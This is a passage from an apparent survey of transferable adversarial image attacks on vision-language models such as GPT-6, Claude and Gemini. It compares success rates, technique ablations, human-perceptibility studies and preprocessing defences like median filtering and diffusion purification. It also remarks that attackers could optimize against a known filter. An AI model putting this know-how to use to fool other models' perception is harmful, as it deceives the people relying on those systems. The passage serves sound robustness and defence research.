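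Zhao and colleagues compared typical successes and failures of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The perturbations in the successes had clearer shapes related to the target, but these shapes may not have caused the success, because the successes also tended to have neater, more central targets. A photograph of a single dog on a plain lawn, for example, may produce a clearer perturbation and also be easier for the victim model to describe in words that the judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues give a few examples and no counts, so it is unclear how often the pattern holds. Comparing successes and failures for the same target on different source pictures would remove the effect of neat targets.

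Recognizable shapes can also appear in perturbations from untargeted attacks. Huang and colleagues examined the universal perturbations that X-Transfer computes to push images away from their original content. Many resemble buildings, with patches of meaningless text-like marks. Huang and colleagues conclude that what people see in these patterns differs greatly from what the models recognize. They also cite earlier work in which the patterns from targeted attacks do resemble the target, so this finding doesn't refute the hypothesis. But it does show that a shape people see in a perturbation need not be what the model recognizes.

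### Recognizable features in classifier perturbations

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how well people recognize the content of perturbations made to fool image classifiers. They suspected that the recognizable parts are hidden because a model's gradient is noisy and because each model has learned only some of the features of, say, a shark.

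To get around both problems, Menn and colleagues made untargeted perturbations for 200 photographs with 270 classifiers. They ran each classifier on ten slightly noisy copies of every photograph, then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Averaging mostly cancels out noise that differs between models and keeps features that many models share.

Menn and colleagues then showed people the averaged perturbations, rescaled to be easy to see, and asked which of 20 classes each one belonged to. Four groups of twelve people judged 50 perturbations each. Excluding the best and worst score in each group, people chose the class of the original photograph 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by guessing. VGG-16, a classifier that was not used to make the averages, was right 56 percent of the time. On perturbations made with a single model, it scored 5.5 percent,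 about the same as guessing.

This is good evidence that perturbations can contain recognizable features, but the features people recognized were those of the source image. The averaged perturbation for a shark photograph looks like a negative of the shark. Adding it to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the shark, which Menn and colleagues call masking. An attack that has to make a VLM report a dog must also add new features.

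Menn and colleagues show two examples of targeted attacks in which new features appear. A hen gains a larger and redder crest when the target is a cock, and a Siamese cat gains orange fur and clearer stripes when the target is a tiger. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, their results were inconclusive. They think each model makes such a change in its own way, so the features cancel out when averaged. Attacks on VLMs usually pair a source with a target at random, so most pairs are more like the car and the snake.

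Still, target shapes may be more common in attacks on VLMs than these results suggest. A perturbation aimed at classifiers that share only the label "snake" can add many different snakes, while M-Attack uses all its surrogates to match the same photograph. Menn and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which perturbations optimized over many random transformations looked more meaningful to people, and random cropping is one such transformation.

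Averaging also made the perturbations more effective. With every colour value changed by about 5 levels, perturbations from a single model lowered the average accuracy of other classifiers from 81.8 to 63.3 percent, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2 percent. Transfer therefore improved as the features became more recognizable, but this doesn't show that the recognizable features were responsible, because averaging over 270 models should improve transfer anyway by cancelling each model's quirks.

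### Vague answers

Li and colleagues' other evidence is that victim models produced vague descriptions, such as "blurry", when earlier attacks failed. They interpret this as the model having detected something unusual but failed to identify it, as one would expect if the perturbation contained a poor drawing of the target.

They summarize the share of vague answers as about 20 percent, but their nine figures average 32 percent. The table gives these figures in percent of failed images, along with the average change to a colour value:

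| Attack | Average change (levels) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 9 | 6 | 11 | 45 |
| AnyAttack | 12 | 13 | 13 | 76 |
| SSA-CWA | 15 | 21 | 29 | 75 |

Vague answers mostly become more common as the average change grows, so a simpler explanation is that the victim models were describing noise. "Blurry" may be a fair description of a noisy photograph. Gemini also gave vague answers three to eight times as often as GPT-4o for the same attack, possibly because it comments on image quality more readily.

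Testing the victim models on pictures with random noise of the same strength would help separate the explanations. If the models called these pictures blurry just as often, vague answers would not be evidence of a half-drawn target. It would also help to know how often M-Attack's failures produced vague answers, but Li and colleagues report those rates only for the three older attacks.

M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98 percent of images against GPT-o3, a model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In some responses, GPT-o3 remarked that a picture looked "glitchy" or that the central area was uncertain, zoomed in to inspect it, and still gave an answer close to the target. Zooming in may not help much because M-Attack-V2 optimizes the perturbation on enlarged crops, so an enlarged crop probably also resembles the target to the encoder.

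### What people noticed

Zhao and colleagues ran two studies with human viewers. In one, participants saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and labelled each as perturbed or clean. With a perturbation budget of 16, they flagged 42 percent of the altered pictures and 2 percent of the clean ones. With a budget of 8, the rates were 27.4 percent and 6.9 percent.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that people can see the target in most successful images. With a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98 percent of images against Grok 4.7, and 72.6 percent of the pictures in the human study passed as clean. If those pictures were typical, at least 70.6 percent of images must have both fooled Grok and looked clean to people. With a budget of 16, the same calculation gives at least 56 percent.

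A participant who recognized a dog in the sky over a beach would presumably have flagged the picture. But participants seem to have flagged pictures only when they were fairly sure, since they made few false alarms with the larger budget. They may have had a faint impression of a dog in some pictures they called clean. Forcing them to choose among several possible targets could reveal such impressions.

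The averages of the ten participant groups differed by only about two percentage points. This could mean that the groups were large, or that the same pictures stood out to nearly everyone. Zhao and colleagues report only the averages, but if the same pictures did stand out, they could check whether the victim models misread those pictures more often than the others.

In the other study, ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. In fact, all 40 were. The table compares the results with the average change to a colour value and the ASR on GPT-6 Astra:

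| Attack | Picked as perturbed (%) | Average change (levels) | ASR on GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84 | 14 | 28 |
| SSA-CWA | 54 | 15 | 11 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32 | 10 | 60 |
| M-Attack | 30 | 8 | 40 |

The percentages picked show only which attacks look more altered than others, and are not detection rates. Everyone had to pick 20 of the 40 pictures, so the four figures would average 50 percent even if nobody could see any difference. If Zhao and colleagues had replaced AnyAttack with a less noticeable attack, the share picked for M-Attack would probably have risen, even with the same M-Attack pictures.

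The ranking still shows that more noticeable perturbations don't necessarily transfer better. People picked AnyAttack's pictures far more often than M-Attack's, but AnyAttack transfers less well. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 were about equally noticeable, although their success rates differed by 20 points. AnyAttack changed the colours slightly less than SSA-CWA, but its pictures stood out more, so people seem to respond to the pattern of the change as well as the amount.

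Neither study asked participants what the target was, so the results measure whether people notice an alteration, not whether they recognize its content. Someone can notice grain or a repeating texture without recognizing a dog in it. AnyAttack's images may stand out because of their template-like texture. In principle, M-Attack's images could look less altered and still give a better hint of the target.

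### Whether the shapes cause the success

Even a clearly visible dog wouldn't fully explain a successful attack. A person who noticed a faint dog over a beach would probably describe a beach with something odd in the sky, but in many successful attacks the victim model describes the dog and leaves out the beach. The hypothesis also has to explain why a faint drawing can affect the model's description more than a full-contrast photograph does.

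If transferable perturbations paint a visible target, an image that fools one competent model should also usually fool another. M-Attack's success rates vary too much between models to fit this prediction. With the same step size, the rate was 94 percent on GPT-4o and 29 percent on Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5 could recognize a dog in an ordinary photograph, so a lack of competence is unlikely to explain its lower rate.

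Li and colleagues' ablation of the surrogates raises a similar difficulty. These are the ASRs in percent after removing one of the three encoders:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Without the patch-32 encoder | 91 | 81 | 3 |
| Without the patch-16 encoder | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without the patch-14 encoder | 66 | 39 | 17 |

Removing the patch-32 encoder, which supplied most of the overall structure, almost eliminated the attack's success on Claude but made little difference on GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues suggest that Claude responds more to consistent overall content, while the other two respond more to detail. If so, the perturbation's effect depends on how each victim processes images, and it is not a drawing that any model can recognize. A similarity between the victim's encoder and one of the surrogates would explain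 the results equally well.

The closest experiment to a direct test of the cause again used classifiers. Menn and colleagues split each averaged perturbation into the part inside the main object's outline and the part in the background, then applied each part separately, changing all values by about 5 levels. The part inside the outline lowered average accuracy from 81.8 percent to between 32 and 37 percent, depending on the attack used to make the perturbations. The background part lowered it only to between 61 and 69 percent, although the background covered slightly more than half of the picture.

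In a follow-up without the added noise, Menn and colleagues increased the strength to about 26 levels. Accuracy fell to as little as 11 percent with the part inside the outline, but stayed at 61 percent or higher with the background part. They conclude that human-identifiable features are critical to fooling the classifiers.

The experiment shows only that changes on the object do more damage than changes around it. Classifiers rely mostly on the object, so this would be expected even if the changes formed no recognizable shape. A useful control would apply an unrecognizable perturbation, such as one made with a single model, inside the same outline. The results also concern masking, where the important pixels are those of the source object. In a targeted attack on a VLM, the target has no outline in the source picture, so researchers would first have to find out where people see it.

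*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the study, isolated the shapes differently. It set all values below the average to zero, which removed much of the background noise. The perturbation still made a classifier mistake a wallet for a mailbag, so the weak values weren't necessary in that case. This doesn't show that the strong values worked because people could recognize them. The two papers share authors, photographs and most of their results, so they aren't independent evidence.

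### Patterns that people can't recognize

The rival explanation is that the surrogate and victim models respond to the same patterns, but these patterns mean nothing to people. Photographs of dogs may reliably contain many textures and small colour differences that nobody notices. A model trained to predict labels or captions would likely learn to use them because they improve its predictions. If two models have learned the same patterns from similar data, an attack can add the patterns for "dog" without drawing anything that looks like a dog.

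The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which both papers by Menn and colleagues discuss. Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures with targeted attacks and labelled each with its target class, so a picture that people would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. Although the training labels looked wrong to people, the classifier was right on up to 63.3 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures. The perturbations must therefore have contained real features of the target classes.

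The experiment doesn't show that these features would look meaningless at higher contrast. Menn and colleagues suggest instead that the perturbations contain recognizable features hidden by noise, and that the new classifier learns from those. An "invisible" pattern may be a faint drawing that anyone could recognize after amplification, or it may remain meaningless at any amplification. Showing people the finished picture can't distinguish between the two, because they wouldn't see the target in either case.

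Results at very small budgets fit either kind of invisible pattern better than a drawing people can see. With a budget of 4, less than 2 percent of the colour range, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 57 percent of images against Grok 4.7, but only 13 to 20 percent against Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT-6 models. Zhao and colleagues didn't test human viewers at this budget, but people flagged few pictures even at a budget of 8. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) also studies targeted attacks with budgets of at most 4, on models including Qwen3-VL. Its attacks match each of the picture's visual tokens to the target's token at the same position, so they may depend more on access to the attacked model than M-Attack-V2 does.

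Other recent papers explain their results by shared features but don't test whether people can recognize those features. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tests untargeted perturbations made on a ResNet-50 classifier against twelve VLMs. Adding its method, LI-Boost, to four existing attacks improved their transfer, which the paper attributes to "model-agnostic adversarial features". The paper infers this from higher success rates, and the inference would hold equally well if people could recognize the features.

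*VEAttack* (2025) found that perturbations made with the vision encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, two open VLMs, rarely worked on other models, and takes this as evidence that encoders differ. Its plot of several encoders' features also shows large differences, and the paper suggests that a change that matters to one encoder may be irrelevant to another. The poor transfer supports this better than the plot does, since encoders that detect the same content can still represent it with different vectors.

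### A direct test

A test of the hypothesis should start by showing people each altered picture at normal size and contrast, without the original, and asking them to choose the target from 20 options. With 100 pictures, someone guessing randomly would get about five right, and eleven or more only about one time in a hundred. A second group should see the unaltered source pictures instead, because a beach may lead people to guess "boat" whatever the perturbation contains. A third group should see only the amplified perturbations. Their answers would show whether the perturbations contain recognizable shapes, even if those shapes are too faint to see in the altered pictures.

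Researchers should then compare people's answers with the victim models' descriptions of each picture. If people can name the target mostly in the pictures that fool the models, this would support the hypothesis. It wouldn't prove it, because some targets could be easier for both people and models to recognize.

The next step is to remove the recognizable parts. Participants could mark the areas of the amplified perturbation that helped them name the target. The perturbation δ then splits into two parts,

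$$\delta = \delta_{\mathrm{shape}} + \delta_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{shape}}$ contains the changes in the marked areas and $\delta_{\mathrm{rest}}$ contains all others. New participants should check that they can no longer name the target from $\delta_{\mathrm{rest}}$. The researchers would then add each part to the source picture separately and measure transfer again.

Any removal weakens an attack, so the test needs a control that removes the same amount of perturbation from areas that nobody marked. It should also include a faint copy of the target photograph, scaled to fit within the pixel budget and added to the source without any optimization. Such a copy contains the target's shapes but none of the patterns that an optimizer would find. The explanations predict different results:

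| Added to the source picture | If recognizable shapes cause transfer | If unrecognizable patterns cause transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the marked areas | Most of the success remains | Success falls sharply |
| Everything except the marked areas | Success falls sharply | Most of the success remains |
| The perturbation minus an equal amount from unmarked areas | Success falls slightly | Success falls about as much as without the marked areas |
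| A faint copy of the target | Success is high if people can name the target | Success is low even if people can name the target |

The faint copy would be the easiest part to test because it requires no surrogate model and no marking. If people could name the target more often in these copies than in M-Attack's images, but victim models still described the source image, recognizable shapes alone could not explain M-Attack's success.

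The test should use several victim models and report the results for each separately. The surrogate ablation suggests that Claude 3.5 depended much more on coarse structure than GPT-4o did, so removing the recognizable shapes might stop the attack on one model and barely weaken it on another.

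## What each technique adds under the same pixel budget

Researchers measure a technique's value either by adding it to a simple attack and seeing how far the success rate rises, or by removing it from a complete attack and seeing how far the rate falls. The two measurements can differ greatly for the same technique, because some techniques depend on each other and others have much the same effect.

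Suppose a basic attack succeeds on 30 percent of images. Adding local matching raises this to 35 percent, adding colour changes instead raises it to 40, and adding both raises it to 60. Local matching therefore adds 5 points to the basic attack, but removing it from the full attack loses 20. The Shapley value is one way to divide the total gain of 30 points. It averages each technique's contribution over both orders of adding them, which gives 12.5 points to local matching and 17.5 to colour changes. But it requires testing every combination, which means 4 tests for two techniques and 32 for five. Most published ablations remove only one component at a time.

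In real attacks too, local matching seems to add more when combined with some other techniques. FOA-Attack, which adds local matching and dynamic surrogate weights to M-Attack, scored only 4.9 points higher with the same surrogates. But removing local matching from IAU-FOA, which also varies brightness and colour, lowered its score by 16.3 points. Momentum seems to overlap with other techniques. Removing it lowered FRA-Attack's score by 22 points on average but M-Attack-V2's by only 5, perhaps because M-Attack-V2 already averages over ten crops.

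### Techniques tested one at a time

The table lists tests in which researchers changed one technique and kept the rest of the attack the same, at the usual pixel budget of 16. The gains are in percentage points of ASR, averaged over the victims.

| Technique | Tested in | How tested | Gain | Victims | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several surrogates instead of one | M-Attack | Removed | About 40 percent (points or share unclear) | Commercial models | 100 |
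| DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B as extra surrogates | M-Attack-V2 | Added | 6.8 | 6 commercial | 100 |
| Changing surrogate weights | IAU-FOA | Removed | 5.5 | 6 commercial | 100 |
| Varying brightness and colour | IAU-FOA | Removed | 18.0 | 6 commercial | 100 |
| Filtering fine patterns from the gradient | FRA-Attack | Removed | 2.4 | 3 commercial | Apparently 1,000 |
| Starting with a coarse target | PRAF-Attack | Removed | 3.8 | 3 commercial, 2 open | 100 |
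| Random crops of the source | M-Attack | Removed | Most attacks fail without them | Commercial models | 100 |
| Averaging over ten crops | M-Attack-V2 | Removed | 12.5 | 2 commercial | 100 |
| Auxiliary target images | M-Attack-V2 without crop averaging | Removed | 10.0 | 2 commercial | 100 |
| Matching groups of patches | IAU-FOA | Removed | 16.3 | 6 commercial | 100 |
| SGHA-Attack's losses on several encoder layers | M-Attack | Added | 24.3 | 3 commercial | 100 |
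| Starting from a trained generator's output | PRAF-Attack | Added | 4.8 | 3 commercial | 3,000 |

The gains can't be added up, because they come from different attacks and victims. Many are also uncertain. In a test with 100 pairs, a gain of up to about 12 to 14 points could be chance if each image worked on either all the victims or none. Varying brightness and colour, matching groups of patches and adding losses on several layers each gained more than that. Using several surrogates and cropping the source also clearly matter, although papers report their effects less precisely. The order of the smaller gains means little, but the generator's small gain is well supported by a test on 3,000 pairs.

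Two approaches are missing from the table. Researchers have tested sets of captions mainly in untargeted attacks on retrieval, which usually use much smaller pixel budgets and also alter the text. Diffusion-based attacks have no pixel budget, so they can't be compared under a fixed one.

### Complete attacks on the same 1,000 pairs

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* compares complete attacks on a larger scale. Every attack in the table had a budget of 16, the same five surrogates and 300 steps. The table includes Chain of Attack (COA), which guides each step with both images and text. These are average ASRs in percent, with 1,000 pairs per victim and a success threshold of 0.5:

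| Attack | Six commercial VLMs | Six open VLMs | Five newer commercial VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.1 | 0.2 | Not tested |
| AnyAttack | 0.6 | 1.2 | Not tested |
| M-Attack | 34.8 | 59.2 | Not tested |
| FOA-Attack | 39.7 | 63.4 | Not tested |
| M-Attack-V2 | 53.7 | 74.7 | 41.7 |
| MPCAttack | 58.9 | 78.5 | 45.2 |
| IAU-FOA | 75.0 | 86.3 | 66.7 |

IAU-FOA had the highest rate on all 17 victims, beating the next best attack by 3 to 31 points. The results on open models are a weaker test of transfer because two of the six victims and one of the surrogates belong to the InternVL3 family. Those two victims account for almost three quarters of MPCAttack's lead over M-Attack-V2 on open models. COA's very low rates may partly reflect how the team ran it, as with AnyAttack.

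With the same surrogates, M-Attack-V2 still led M-Attack by 18.9 points on the commercial models, which suggests that better surrogates don't explain all of its improvement. In M-Attack-V2's own ablation, removing crop averaging and auxiliary images together lowered its score by a similar amount, 19 points on one victim and 26 on another.

The order of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack is less certain. Zhao and colleagues ran both with the same five surrogates as the IAU-FOA team, using 100 pairs per victim, and got these ASRs in percent:

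| Victim | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 98 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 99 |

M-Attack-V2 led by 13.5 points on average in this test, but trailed by 5.2 points on the IAU-FOA team's six commercial models. The gaps on the GPT-6 models are too large to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues' looser success threshold of 0.3 probably doesn't explain the conflict either. When they gave M-Attack-V2 a slightly larger set of surrogates, it also led on the strictest measure, with GPT-6 Astra's description containing every target keyword for 29 percent of its images, compared with 8 percent for MPCAttack. Testing both teams' finished images on the same victims with one judge would show whether the conflict comes from the victims and judges or from how each team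 ran the attacks.

In each paper these comparisons come from, the new attack has the highest average success rate. This is partly expected, since teams are less likely to publish an attack that loses to earlier ones. But it makes the size of a reported lead less trustworthy than the finding that the new attack is ahead.

Three papers have measured FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack with 1,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues, who developed FOA-Attack, found an average lead of 10.5 points on five commercial models. The IAU-FOA team, which Jia also led, later found a lead of 4.9 points on six newer models. Zhao and colleagues found a lead of 3.4 points on five still newer models, although FOA-Attack trailed by 8 points on GPT-6 Luna. The papers used different victim and surrogate models, so the decline may not reflect bias. Zhao and colleagues helped create M-Attack and had no reason to favour FOA-Attack,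 so their result is good evidence that the lead is real but small.

### Smaller pixel budgets

A comparison at ε = 16 covers only one pixel budget, so the next table gives ASRs in percent at three budgets, with 100 pairs per victim. The results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 come from Li and colleagues, and the rest from Zhao and colleagues.

| Victim | M-Attack, ε = 4 | M-Attack, ε = 8 | M-Attack, ε = 16 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 4 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 8 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 16 |
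|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 82 | 95 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 | 46 | 78 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 | 1 | 5 | 29 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 23 | 40 | 13 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 18 | 40 | 20 | 51 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 49 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 47 | 88 | 20 | 69 | 94 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 75 | 95 | 57 | 98 | 100 |

The effect of doubling the budget varies widely by victim. On GPT-4o, M-Attack gained 56 points when the budget rose from 4 to 8, but only 13 more when it rose from 8 to 16. On Claude 3.5, the same steps gained 4 and 24 points. The rates probably follow an S-shaped curve on each victim. A budget of 16 is near the top of the curve for GPT-4o but still near the start for Claude 3.5.

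The pixel budget also affects how much an improved method seems to add. On Grok 4.7, M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack shrank from 33 points at a budget of 4 to 23 at 8 and 5 at 16, but on GPT-6 Astra it grew from 9 to 21 to 28 points over the same budgets. Someone who tested only Grok at the largest budget would conclude that M-Attack-V2 hardly improves on M-Attack. Most of the ablations use only a budget of 16, so they don't show whether a technique would matter more or less at smaller budgets.

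The table also shows that M-Attack-V2 with a budget of 8 did better than M-Attack with 16 on four of the five newer victims, all except Gemini 3.8 Flash. On those four, switching to M-Attack-V2, which also uses different surrogates, therefore helped about as much as doubling the budget. For a defender, a budget that seems safe against one attack may not be safe against its successor.

Attacks with the same pixel budget also differ in how much of it they use. M-Attack-V2 uses more than M-Attack, and MPCAttack uses slightly more still, changing colour values by about 11 levels on average at ε = 16.

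### Changes between model generations

M-Attack is the most useful attack for comparing model generations, because researchers have tested it on victims released over more than two years. These are its ASRs in percent at a budget of 16 and a success threshold of 0.3:

| Company | Earlier victims | Later victims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95, o1 94, GPT-4.5 95, GPT-5 98 | GPT-6 Astra 40, GPT-6.1 Sol 40, GPT-6 Luna 24 |
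| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 29, Claude 3.7 37 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 85 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 78 | Gemini 3.8 Flash 88 |

OpenAI's newer models were harder to fool, while Anthropic's went from the hardest to fool in the early tests to among the easiest in the later ones. The change of judge between the earlier and later tests can't explain why the results moved in opposite directions.

Results with a threshold of 0.5 show the same pattern. In Jia and colleagues' test, M-Attack scored 60.3 percent on GPT-4o and 6.0 percent on Claude 3.5. In the IAU-FOA team's later test, it scored 28.5 percent on GPT-5.5 and 53.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.8. The later test used five surrogates instead of three, which may have raised both newer figures but can't explain why the GPT rate fell.

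The drop on OpenAI's models may have been less sudden than it appears in the table. Yao and colleagues measured only 74 percent for M-Attack on GPT-5, while Zhao and colleagues measured 98 percent. More reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the drop, because Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort, and when they raised GPT-5's effort from low to high, M-Attack's rate fell only from 98 to 93 percent.

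The IAU-FOA team also compared closely related models, with the same judge and 1,000 pairs per victim. The table gives ASRs in percent, averaged where there are several models:

| Older and newer victims | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then three GPT-5.6 models | 41.9 → 28.8 | 42.2 → 28.8 | 68.4 → 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Opus 5 | 72.3 → 66.9 | 72.4 → 68.3 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
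| Gemini 3.5 Flash, then Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.5 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 71.3 | 77.6 → 81.2 |

For each company, the success rates of all three attacks changed in the same direction, so the changes probably come from the victim models and not from a weakness of one attack. But a company's newer models were not consistently harder or easier to fool. Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to fool than Opus 4.8, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much easier to fool than Claude 3.5.

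The published tests don't identify the causes. A company may have replaced the vision encoder, changed how it resizes pictures, or trained the model on altered images. The language model may also handle conflicting visual evidence differently. A low success rate therefore isn't proof of a deliberate defence, and the same company's next model could lose the advantage by accident.

### Filtering pictures before the model reads them

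A service can try to remove a perturbation by processing each picture before the VLM receives it. The IAU-FOA team tested six such defences. Reducing colour depth rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels. Total-variation minimization rebuilds the picture with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels, and a median filter replaces each value with the middle one of the nine in its three-by-three neighbourhood. ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks trained to reconstruct a clean picture. The table gives average ASRs in percent on six commercial victims, with 100 pairs each:

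| Defence | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Reduced colour depth | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimization | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median filter | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

Reducing colour depth does so little because rounding preserves much of the perturbation on average, even though the 16 remaining levels are 17 apart and the attack can't change any value by more than 16. A change of 10 carries a value across a rounding boundary in about 10 of 17 cases, and each crossing changes the rounded value by 17, so the average change over many pixels is still about 10.

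The median filter combines neighbouring pixels, so it removes fine patterns that rounding leaves in place. It worked almost as well as DISCO, although it needs no training. Still, IAU-FOA kept about 70 percent of its original success under either defence, compared with roughly half for the other two attacks. The team didn't test IAU-FOA's components against the defences, so it isn't clear which component provides this resistance.

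Diffusion purification with DiffPure can go much further, since adding more noise before the diffusion model cleans the picture erases more of the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tested a mild and a strong version with 100 pairs per victim. The ASRs are again in percent:

| Attack and defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, JPEG | 91 | 34 | 76 |
| M-Attack, mild purification | 43 | 10 | 32 |
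| M-Attack, strong purification | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| M-Attack-V2, JPEG | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| M-Attack-V2, mild purification | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| M-Attack-V2, strong purification | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Without a defence, M-Attack-V2 scored 99, 67 and 97 percent on these victims. JPEG compression made a clear difference only on Gemini. Mild purification left M-Attack-V2 well ahead of M-Attack, but strong purification reduced both to the level of attacks that hardly work. The remaining differences of a few points are too small to rank the attacks.

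Strong purification adds so much noise that it also destroys parts of the original picture. Zhao and colleagues say that at this strength it approaches generating a new image. Neither team reports how well the VLMs described unaltered pictures after each defence, and small text or faces might suffer badly. Some failed attacks may still have produced vague or wrong answers.

These tests may also overstate how well the defences work, because the attackers didn't prepare for them. An attacker who expected a median filter could include it among the random transformations during optimization.

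### Computing cost

The comparisons fix the number of steps at 300, but the attacks compute different numbers of gradients per step. With five surrogates and one crop, M-Attack computes 1,500 gradients per image. IAU-FOA uses five copies of the picture and computes 7,500, and M-Attack-V2 computes 15,000 with its usual ten crops. Some of the improvement over M-Attack may therefore come from extra computation. Li and colleagues report that 200 more steps improved M-Attack's results by about 10 percent on both Gemini and Claude.

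Computation can't explain IAU-FOA's lead over M-Attack-V2, though. IAU-FOA averaged 69.5 percent on 100 pairs after 100 steps, or 2,500 gradient calculations. M-Attack-V2 reached 63.8 percent after 300 steps, also on 100 pairs.

With two crops per step, M-Attack-V2 runs almost as fast as M-Attack, and it gained 13 points on Claude 3.7 and 6 on GPT-4o. The ten-crop version gained about 30 points on Claude 3.7, partly because it used different surrogates. With the same surrogates, each of its steps takes 50 units of computation by Zhao and colleagues' formula, compared with 3 for M-Attack. By Shahgir and colleagues' count, it uses about 24 times as many operations per image as MPCAttack.

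FOA-Attack spends extra computation on its repeated attempts with more clusters of patch tokens. Jia and colleagues measured the total time and the ASR on 100 images:

| Attack | Minutes | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 90 | 73 | 10 |
| FOA-Attack, one attempt | 113 | 76 | 12 |
| FOA-Attack, up to two attempts | 217 | 81 | 16 |
| FOA-Attack, up to three attempts | 315 | 83 | 17 |
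| FOA-Attack, up to four attempts | 410 | 84 | 18 |

Jia and colleagues gave FOA-Attack two attempts in their main results. With one attempt, it beat M-Attack by only 2 or 3 points, so more than half of its advantage in this test came from the second attempt, which nearly doubled the time. M-Attack had only one attempt, and rerunning it on its failures with new random crops would show how much of the gain comes from the additional clusters and how much from trying twice.
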